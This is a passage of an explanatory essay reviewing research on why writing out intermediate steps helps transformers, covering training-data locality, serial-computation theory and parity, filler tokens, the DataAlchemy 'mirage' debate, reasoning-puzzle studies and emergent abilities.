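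Yin and Wang also found that training data can be too local. Accuracy stayed low when the fragments were shorter than about 0.3 of the full chain, and rose sharply beyond that length. Every link occurred at least 46 times with each of its values, even in the sparsest training set, so missing links did not cause the low accuracy. Khona and colleagues found that steps helped most when training paths were shortest, but they compared stepwise with direct prediction, whereas Yin and Wang tested only the stepwise method. FTCT therefore shows when a transformer can join fragments, but not when joining them works better than answering immediately.

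The same division between links and route appeared inside the networks. A pair of attention heads in different layers, known as induction heads, supplied the order by finding the current letter in the worked example and copying the letter that followed it. To study how the networks calculated values, Yin and Wang changed earlier numbers at random and trained linear probes to read the changed numbers from the networks' internal activity. On test chains, the probes recovered the number that the next value depended on in roughly 78% of cases, and other numbers in under 5%. A transformer with two layers and two heads per layer solved a five-letter version perfectly, while one with a single layer and a single head almost always failed.

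The threshold also appeared in versions of GPT-2 with up to 774 million weights, but these models were less stable and needed more training data. Yin and Wang caution that their conclusions may not apply directly to models trained on natural text.

### Looking for the effect in natural text

A direct test would be to train language models on more local and less local versions of the same natural text and compare their reasoning gaps. No one appears to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from questions that require two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

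In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran an experiment similar to the Bayes-net manipulation. They fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about people's spouses and where those spouses were born. When the two facts were in separate documents, all four models performed at chance when answering directly, although they had learned each fact and usually succeeded when they wrote out the steps. When the two facts were always in the same document, Llama 3 8B's direct answers were better than chance, as the locality hypothesis predicts.

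Another experiment by Balesni and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They taught Llama 3 8B only one invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and asked about a real property of that language, such as its creator. No training document could have linked the person to the creator, yet the model's direct answers were right about 20% of the time. So a model can sometimes combine facts from separate documents without writing out the steps. It is still unexplained why learning one of the facts from natural text helps.

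Facts added to a finished model by fine-tuning might be unusually hard to combine, so Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered about 97% of questions on single facts correctly, but only about 1% of direct questions that combined facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding text that stated combined facts raised this to as much as 76% for the people it covered, but it stayed at 1 to 2% for everyone else. The failure is evidently not limited to fine-tuning. However, they tested only direct answers, and they leave open whether related facts that happen to appear in the same long natural document could have the same effect as the added text.

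In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested already trained models on real facts. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept 7,232 questions for which the first entity and the answer never occurred in the same document. A question might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. Among questions whose facts GPT-4o could recall individually, it answered 7.6% correctly without written steps and 92.8% with them. On a comparable set without this filtering and the other safeguards against guessing, the models' success rate without written steps was on average about three times as high.

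This large reasoning gap appears where the locality hypothesis predicts it, in models trained on natural text. The evidence is correlational, because Yang and colleagues did not change the training data, and their safeguards removed easy guesses as well as entities that occur together. The gap also varied far more than co-occurrence alone can explain. GPT-4o's direct success rate was 84.5% when the intermediate fact was a country and 5.7% when it was a year, although the filter applied to both. Yang and colleagues suspect that models encounter facts about countries together, or already combined, more often during training.

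They could check the training text only for OLMo 7B, an open model whose training sequences are all available in order. They found 110 questions whose separate facts the model had learned at some point. For 12 of these, it first learned the two facts and later began to answer the combined question directly, although the first entity and the answer had never occurred together in its training text.

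## Why steps help when a problem needs serial computation

The locality hypothesis attributes the reasoning gap to what is missing from the training data. A second explanation is that a transformer may have too few layers for problems that need a long sequence of operations, each using the result of the one before. Writing out steps gives it extra rounds of processing. If this is right, steps should help even when the training data covers everything.

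The usual example is parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. One method is to read from left to right and keep a running bit that starts at 0 and flips at every 1:

| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last running bit is 1, so the number of ones is odd (there are five). A network that writes out the running bits needs only the previous running bit and the next input bit at each step. It writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

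A network that answers at once has to compute the parity of the string within its layers. If each layer handled one bit, eight bits would take eight layers. Combining the bits in pairs takes three rounds for eight bits and ten for 1,024, so the number of rounds still grows with the length of the string. The network can also count the ones, which takes a single layer. An attention head that weights all positions equally gives the fraction of ones, here 5/8, and the feed-forward network then has to map 5/8 to "odd" but 4/8 and 6/8 to "even". In a long string, however, these fractions lie very close together. The network also can't approximate the answer by ignoring some of the bits, because flipping any bit flips the answer.

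Parity does not strictly require serial computation, since counting works in principle. It is still very hard to learn without steps, and much of the research on parity is about distinguishing what is hard to compute without steps from what is hard to learn without them.

### What a transformer can compute

Theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length, and some gates can take a majority vote. AC⁰ is the same class without majority gates, and it does not contain parity. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers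 without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this to two school exercises, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. They assumed that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of problems whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Under these assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can answer either exercise directly at every length. If it writes out the working, a transformer of constant size is enough, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, so the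 effective depth grows with the length of the working.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute, and also assumes logarithmic precision. A logarithmic number of steps, about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens, adds little at most. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, including the two-state machine that tracks running parity. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The positive results are for an idealised transformer, in which each head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects and the normalisation is slightly more general than usual.

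*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that precision stays constant and that the network rounds after every addition, which is closer to real hardware. Without steps, such a transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰, so it cannot compute parity for arbitrarily long strings. With T steps, it can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate per step. The proof allows the network's width to grow with the logarithm of the input length and its weights to differ for each length.

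None of these theorems says that a given network will fail on eight bits, or on 800. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) makes this point about another theorem, by Chen, Peng and Wu, which guarantees failure without steps when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the precision in bits, n the input length and L the depth. Even with L = 1 and a left-hand side of only 10,000, n would have to be at least 10⁶⁴. Theorems like this identify a real limit of the design, but experiments are needed to show whether it matters at ordinary input lengths.

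### More computation or more feedback?

Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on their two exercises and on two other multi-step problems. With three layers and written steps, the networks were almost perfect. Networks that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with five layers. These results support the serial explanation less strongly than they seem to, because a network trained on written steps not only performs more operations in sequence but also gets feedback on every intermediate result during training.

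Li and colleagues separated the two with a control condition called "hint", in which the network had to give the running result at each input position. It got the same intermediate answers as feedback but could not use its own earlier outputs. The hardest test for direct prediction was working out the final order of five objects after a sequence of shuffles. Unlike parity, this problem lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Only the networks that wrote steps solved it well. The others mostly scored about 20%, which is chance, so the extra feedback was not enough for this serial problem. On addition modulo 7, which is parallelisable like parity, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths.

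A network can have enough serial computation for a task and still fail to learn it. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) shows this with a harder form of parity, in which only a secret subset of the 64 input bits counts. With 32 secret bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. The "direct" network was a one-layer transformer that ran 31 times on its own output, which gave it enough serial computation, but it got feedback only on the final answer and learned nothing. A network with feedback on every step also failed if it had to build on its own early mistakes. Training succeeded when the network received the correct earlier steps (teacher forcing), or when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

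Kim and Suzuki's theory explains why direct training fails. There are so many possible subsets that the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, hardly depends on which subset is correct. A little worst-case noise hides the difference. With teacher forcing, a single update is enough. But their network had the rule for combining two bits built in, and only had to learn which bits to combine.

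*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can represent this kind of parity without steps. But the number of examples needed to learn it that way grows exponentially with the number of secret bits, assuming limited memory and a fixed number of passes through the data. With steps, the number of examples grows almost in proportion to the length of the string. Steps help because no single input bit is correlated with the final answer when there is more than one secret bit, but once the network knows the previous running bit, a single secret bit determines the next running bit, and training can find that secret bit.

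In experiments with 100-bit strings, one-layer networks without steps failed to learn within ten million examples when there were four or more secret bits. With steps, they learned even when the answer depended on all 100 bits. On a smaller problem, with six secret bits out of 20, most networks without steps eventually reached perfect accuracy when given 10,000 examples and up to 1,000 passes through them. Their accuracy rose suddenly after a long plateau. Five passes were enough for networks trained with steps.

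This makes the serial explanation similar to the locality explanation. In both, a step helps because the next token depends on only a few others, although in the Bayes nets the difficulty is that distant variables never occur together. Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen2-7B, a language model trained on natural text. Its attention was more concentrated when school maths problems came with worked solutions than when the same problems came with only the final answers. This fits their explanation but does not show that concentrated attention improves the model's answers.

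### How a small transformer carries out the steps

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) examined a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer after it had learned to write the running bits of ordinary parity. They found a mechanism they call an iteration head, which the string 10110011 can illustrate. The input bits occupy positions 1 to 8, and an end-of-input marker occupies position 9. The network has written the running bits 1, 1 and 0 at positions 10 to 12 and now has to write the fourth.

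1. At position 12, the attention head in the first layer attends to the end-of-input marker and retrieves its position, 9.
2. The first feed-forward network calculates which input bit comes next: 12 − 9 + 1 = 4.
3. The attention head in the second layer attends to position 4 and retrieves the bit there, a 1.
4. The second feed-forward network combines this 1 with the last running bit, 0, and the network writes 1.

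To check that the network uses these two attention patterns, Cabannes and colleagues removed all other attention, and accuracy stayed perfect. When they instead removed the attention to the marker or to the next input bit, accuracy fell almost to chance.

Only the last operation is specific to parity. The others find the next input, regardless of what the network then does with it. Cabannes and colleagues therefore trained a network to copy strings, then retrained only its second feed-forward layer on parity. The network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data.

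Cabannes and colleagues also tried a task in which each new value is the old value times the input, plus 1, modulo 11. Networks learned this faster than parity, probably because the order of the inputs matters and there are fewer ways to solve it. A network trained on this task for 200 passes and then switched to parity could master parity within 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for a network trained on parity alone. They suggest that code and mathematics in the training data of large models could help with other reasoning in the same way, but they did not test this on a large model.

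*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes how a one-layer transformer that has learned to tell whether a string begins and ends with the same letter can also compute parity without retraining. It applies the check repeatedly and writes down each result. This works because, on a two-letter string, the check amounts to the rule for updating the running parity bit.

Writing out steps does not always improve accuracy, even on parity. Cabannes and colleagues found that direct prediction was more accurate with strings of up to 32 bits and a narrow network (32 numbers per token). A narrow network has trouble subtracting positions, whereas adding up 32 bits is comparatively easy. This result is expected for a problem that a network can solve by counting.

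### When steps speed up learning, and when they come apart from the answer

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, compared training with and without steps on four tasks. They invented facts about 1,000 entities and taught 12-layer transformers all of them individually. The networks also trained on questions that combine facts, but only about 90% of the entities, and the test used the rest. After up to 200,000 updates, with the largest share of combined questions, accuracy on the test entities was:

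| Task | With steps | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three entities has the highest or lowest value? | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities by value | 92% | 18% |
| Sort four entities by value | 83% | 4% |
| Follow two relations, such as employer and then city | 100% | 0% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

Writing out steps made little difference to the easy comparison, helped a great deal with sorting, and made almost no difference to the last task. In that task, the networks usually listed the candidates for each condition correctly, but the steps left the hardest operation, finding the candidate common to all the lists, for the end, and the networks could not do it.

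Pengmei and colleagues take the result for two relations as evidence that steps let a transformer solve sequential problems it could not solve otherwise. This is doubtful, because two lookups are not many for 12 layers, and the direct network answered such questions perfectly for the entities it had trained on. Facts about the test entities had appeared only separately, so locality explains the result at least as well.

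They also fitted the learning curves with a formula in which accuracy after t updates is

L / (1 + exp(−k(log t − log t₀)))

L is the highest accuracy the curve approaches, k is its steepness, and t₀ is the number of updates at which it reaches half of L. For sorting with steps, t₀ was about 55,000 updates for three entities and 118,000 for five. With fewer combined questions in the training data, t₀ for three entities rose to 86,000. Pengmei and colleagues compare steps to a catalyst that lowers the energy barrier of a chemical reaction. The formula fits fairly well, but they did not measure any barrier independently, so the comparison describes the speed-up but does not explain it.

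Partway through training, the networks often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps. These mismatches rose to a peak and then disappeared as training continued. They were more common and lasted longer on harder tasks. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that networks find shortcuts to the answer before they learn to follow their own steps.

Their measure probably exaggerates this. It is the share of right answers minus the share of outputs that are right throughout, and in sorting, an answer gets partial credit for each entity in the right place. In a comparison, a network can also get the shortest person's height wrong and still correctly name the tallest, using exactly the steps it wrote. A test of whether an answer depends on the steps would have to change a written value that matters to the answer and check whether the answer changes.

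### Can meaningless tokens do the same job?

If steps help by giving a network more computation, the words in them might not matter. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by replacing the steps with dots. In one task, 3SUM, the network must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. A four-layer transformer with 34 million weights reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer, but failed on longer lists without them. On a second task, which involved pairs in disguised lists, accuracy with dots was 94%.

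The dots let the model do more work in parallel. Each dot can add up a different pair of items in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next, and the answer token then checks whether any dot has found one. The dots don't lengthen the longest chain of operations, because a dot, unlike a written result, carries no information back to the first layer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many such tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, dots should therefore not be enough for the sequence of shuffles at every length.

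London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, found that two-layer transformers learned parity when given meaningless extra tokens and apparently could not learn it without them. An improvement on parity from extra tokens is therefore poor evidence that a network needed serial computation.

The networks learned to use the dots only when Pfau and colleagues mixed the dotted examples with others that spelled out the sums of all pairs, which the network could compute in parallel. When the choice of each written step instead depended on earlier results, as it does when people reason, the networks did not learn to use the dots. This may be why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of 2023, gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary questions. The result also fits the Bayes-net experiment, where irrelevant steps did not help.

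### Telling the two explanations apart

Prystawski and colleagues varied the locality of the training data, and Li and colleagues varied the number of layers. An experiment would have to vary both in one task to separate the explanations. The task could use sequences of shuffles, with 16 in every sequence so that length did not become a third cause. Some networks would train only on the combined result of two or three neighbouring shuffles, and others on stretches of every length. Running the same layers a few times or many times per token would vary the amount of serial computation. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that such loops add sequential depth, while filler tokens add workspace. Each network would answer directly, after filler dots, and after written steps.

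If locality is the cause, the reasoning gap should close when training covers long stretches, and remain after local training regardless of how many loops the network has. If serial computation is the cause, the gap should remain in a network with few loops even when training has full coverage. Adding loops should then close it, but adding dots instead of loops should not. Kim and Suzuki's failed "direct" network is a reason for caution, because a network may have enough loops and still not learn to use them, so some of the looped networks would need feedback on intermediate results.

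Both explanations can be true because they concern different obstacles, and there is good evidence for each. Li and colleagues trained on fresh sequences of the same length as the test sequences, so missing combinations cannot explain why direct prediction failed on the shuffles. In the Bayes nets, the gap changed with the training data even though the network stayed the same, so a lack of layers cannot explain the change. One written step can also remove both obstacles. In the example of France's climate, writing "Paris" leads on to a familiar kind of text and gives the first layer a new input.

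## Whether learned steps carry over to unfamiliar problems

The experiments on serial computation mostly tested networks on problems of the same length and form as the training problems, so a network could have learned steps that work only on such problems. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a toy task called DataAlchemy and found that accuracy fell to almost nothing when they changed the test problems in various ways. They concluded that chains of thought in language models generally have the same weakness. The measurements are clear, but they don't support a conclusion that broad.

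### DataAlchemy

DataAlchemy consists of operations on short strings of letters. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping round at the end, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. A problem gives a string and two operations, and the network writes the result of the first operation before its answer:

APPL F1 F2 → NCCY F2 → CCYN

A program can work out the correct step and answer for each of the 456,976 strings of four letters. The standard network was a version of GPT-2 with four layers and 68,000 weights, trained from scratch. An output counted as correct only if both the step and the answer were right.

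| Change in the test | Trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| One combination withheld | F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0.01% |
| Three combinations withheld | F1 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% |
| New operation | F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% |
| New letters | A to M | N to Z | 0% |
| New length | four letters | two, three, five or six letters | 0% |

Even the 0.01% is a coincidence, because F1 and F2 give the same result for some strings, such as ANAN. There are 26 of these among the 456,976 strings, which rounds to 0.01%.

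When F1 F1 was the only combination withheld, the networks wrote the first step correctly every time and then applied F2 instead of F1. Every training example that began with F1 had continued with F2, so the examples fitted the rule "after F1, apply F2" just as well as the intended rule, "apply the operation that the second label names". Two operations allow only four combinations, so withholding any one of them creates this ambiguity. The experiment shows that the networks did not learn the intended rule, but the training data did not favour it.

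Networks could also reach right answers through wrong steps. Those trained only on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 got every step wrong but every answer right, because these two operations give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues then paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, so that the order did change the result. Networks trained on one order of this pair and tested on the other got every step and every answer wrong.

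Some of the other tests require knowledge that the training data could not provide. Letters are arbitrary tokens to a network, so if it has trained on F2 F1 only with the letters A to M, it has no example of what F1 does to an N. Similarly, a five-letter string has a letter where the training problems always had an operation label. When Zhao and colleagues joined the training problems together and cut the text into segments, so that lengths varied, accuracy on other lengths improved. They also tested changes of format by inserting, deleting or replacing random tokens. These changes reduced accuracy when they affected the letters or operation labels, but rarely mattered elsewhere in the prompt. However, replacing a letter removes information needed for the answer, so a person would fail too.

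Fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the data for a new combination was generally enough for accuracy to rise quickly, and recovery was faster when the change was smaller. If this is a share of all the four-letter strings, it comes to about 70 problems. Zhao and colleagues regard fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But a network that had only memorised 70 problems would still fail on the other 456,906 strings. Where both operations were already familiar, the quick recovery suggests that the network had learned them in a reusable form and needed only examples of how the labels combine.

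### What the theorems add

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that accuracy must depend on how far the test problems are from the training problems. Their main theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible error on a single problem and n is the number of training problems. Δ measures the distance between the training and test problems, from 0 if they come from the same distribution to 1 if they have no problem in common. In the tests with new combinations of operations, no test problem occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. Since the error cannot exceed B, the theorem is compatible with every possible result on these tests, including perfect accuracy.

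According to a second theorem, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of unfamiliar features in a problem. But the proof assumes this result, because it assumes that each unfamiliar feature multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below one. The argument that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage therefore rests on the experiments.

### From small networks to a general claim

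Zhao and colleagues (2026) published the paper in the Findings of ACL 2026, and the expanded version covers much larger models. Networks of two designs, with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, showed the same pattern. The larger ones did better on problems close to the training data but still failed on more distant ones.

The expanded version also includes two models pretrained on natural text, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, which Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on DataAlchemy. Both solved every familiar problem. On a withheld combination, Llama got 8.52% right and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-operation problems, neither model solved any one-operation problems, and on three-operation problems Llama scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%. With noise in 5% of the tokens, Llama's accuracy was 32.3% and Qwen's about 10%.

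This result answers the objection that only tiny networks fail. It is weaker evidence about how large models normally reason, because the fine-tuning used about three million problems (24,000 updates of 128 problems each). Training on that many problems with exactly two operations may well teach a model always to write two operations, whatever it could do before.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage that vanishes when it is pushed beyond training distributions". They argue that it is sophisticated pattern matching, and that fluent steps can give users false confidence in a wrong answer.

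Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, argues that the toy task does not support this conclusion. He distinguishes reasoning, which involves weighing several approaches and abandoning bad ones, from computation, which follows a set procedure. Every DataAlchemy problem has only one correct next step, and none of the training examples includes a mistake that is then corrected. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought before answering, often write "wait" and change direction. Goedecke thinks they need human language to do this.

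I would not go as far as he does on language, but his distinction matters.

DataAlchemy tests whether a network can carry out familiar operations in an unfamiliar arrangement. This is part of reasoning, since a model that can't do it will also struggle with harder problems. But the task cannot show what happens when a model can notice an error and try something else.

Goedecke also considers the networks too small, an objection the expanded paper has largely answered. His estimate of about 600,000 weights is higher than the standard version's actual count. His last objection still stands. Zhao and colleagues never define the "genuine" reasoning they find missing, and they don't compare the networks with people, who also rely on templates and often reason badly outside their own field.

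Zhao and colleagues' best reply is that in DataAlchemy the experimenter knows exactly what is new to the model. Large models train on so much text that nobody can be sure a test problem is unfamiliar, and a model may have been trained on the benchmark itself. The same errors also recur in DataAlchemy across model designs and sizes. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't justify extending the result to all language models. Their training data is vastly more varied, and in DataAlchemy accuracy rose when the training data became more varied.

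Results from other toy tasks contradict the claim that learned steps never carry over to unfamiliar problems. In Yin and Wang's FTCT experiments, transformers trained only on fragments of chains could write out whole chains after one worked example.

### Toy puzzles for finished models

Another method is to give toy puzzles to models already in use, without changing their training. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so adding disks makes the puzzle longer without changing its rules.

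On the easiest puzzles, models without long chains of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed almost completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

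*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blames the models' failures on the design of the tests. Each move takes about ten tokens to list, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out full solutions to puzzles with more than 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they were usually right, though he ran few trials. He concedes that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit, and suggests that they chose to cut their answers short.

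The program test is weak evidence because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, so a model can reproduce one without being able to carry it out. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the output limit more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks.

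A small error rate also causes more failures when solutions are longer. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would complete the 31 moves for five disks without a mistake in 73% of attempts, but the 255 moves for eight disks in only 8%, even though it was equally reliable at every move. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

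Lawsen's other objection invalidated some of the results. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing those versions. Their revised paper omits those versions, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. It keeps the main conclusion because the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

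When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled far more with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models they tested did worse at River Crossing than at the Tower of Hanoi because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That would fit the explanation Zhao and colleagues give for DataAlchemy. But Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what was in the training data, so they cannot test the idea.

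*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* examines steps that a model gets from its prompt. The prompts contained worked examples, of varying generality, for Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Two leading language models of the time improved substantially only when the examples closely matched the type of problem, and the benefit faded quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. If the models had learned a general procedure, taller stacks should have made much less difference. As in DataAlchemy, steps that worked on familiar sizes did not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but these were large models that had not been fine-tuned on the puzzle.

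### Problems that nobody had solved

Learned steps can carry over to unfamiliar problems. By late 2026, models had repeatedly used them to solve problems whose solutions nobody knew. One case concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be made true grows exponentially in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it.

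A model built by OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, ETH for short, in October 2026. It found an algorithm for this problem whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so it has no practical use. He also confirms that OpenAI's computer-checked statement expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat different bound. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

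Neither refutation could have been copied from the training data, since no one had found one before. An account that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows more clearly how such work proceeds. An employee who is not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. The model tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. On a second attempt it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran thousands of numerical checks, reviewed one another's work and found a new lower bound, though not a proof of the hypothesis. This is the choosing and revising that Goedecke finds missing from DataAlchemy. The copies also wrote and ran programs, so the result cannot be attributed to written steps alone.

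DataAlchemy's central test consists of new combinations of familiar operations, and Zhao and colleagues count failure on it as evidence for their mirage view. Such a proof is therefore evidence against that view even if, as a defender could answer, each step resembles mathematics the model has met before and only the combination is new.

The refutations therefore rule out the claim that learned steps never work on unfamiliar problems, but they don't show how often the steps succeed there. They also don't contradict the DataAlchemy measurements. Small networks trained on a few combinations, one length and one format fail when any of these changes, and so do larger models after heavy fine-tuning on the same narrow data.

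## Sudden learning from combined skills, hidden progress and choice of metric

In 2022, prompting a language model to write out its steps, called a chain of thought, gave better answers than asking directly only if the model's training had used about 10²³ arithmetic operations or more, which then meant roughly 100 billion weights. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

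Arithmetic is their best-known example. On short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected its design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and 540 billion weights.

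Wei and colleagues stress that better training data can lower these thresholds. Most of their curves are based on a few model sizes, with one training run at each.

### A smooth improvement that looks like a jump

Small error rates add up over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. On problems with ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves about one in a thousand. At 90% per step it solves 35% (0.9¹⁰), and at 99% it solves 90%. If accuracy per step rises steadily from 50% to 99% as models get larger, the share of problems solved stays near zero for much of that range and then rises steeply.

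Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps arise this way. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four versions of GPT-3, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. On problems with longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, and found steady improvement instead of a jump. They also added more questions, because a model that gets one sum in 10,000 right will usually score zero on a test of 500. On the larger test, even the smallest GPT-3 scored above chance.

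Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because each answer is a single choice. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on every question, its score goes from 0 to 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had marked by hand in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two metrics, multiple choice and exact match. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the squared error of its probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They could also create jumps by changing the metric. Small networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they had to classify several characters in a row correctly to score a point.

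This is convincing for the cases Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth, because the four GPT-3 models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights, and a sudden change between the last two would look like an ordinary rise on a graph. They also say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' error on the correct answer was falling at sizes where accuracy had not yet moved, but they could not tell from this at what size accuracy would rise.

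Lubana and colleagues object that a continuous metric can ignore the structure of the task. For example, the sum of 10 and 11 is 21. A metric that compares digits scores the wrong answers 22 and 11 equally, because each has one digit that is off by one, even though 22 misses by 1 and 11 misses by 10. A model could improve steadily on such a metric without getting better at addition. The objection is fair, though the example does not show that a metric that accounts for place value would jump. Lubana and colleagues also point to studies in which continuous metrics changed suddenly when the model learned something new. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar middle position, that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

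### When a task needs every skill at once

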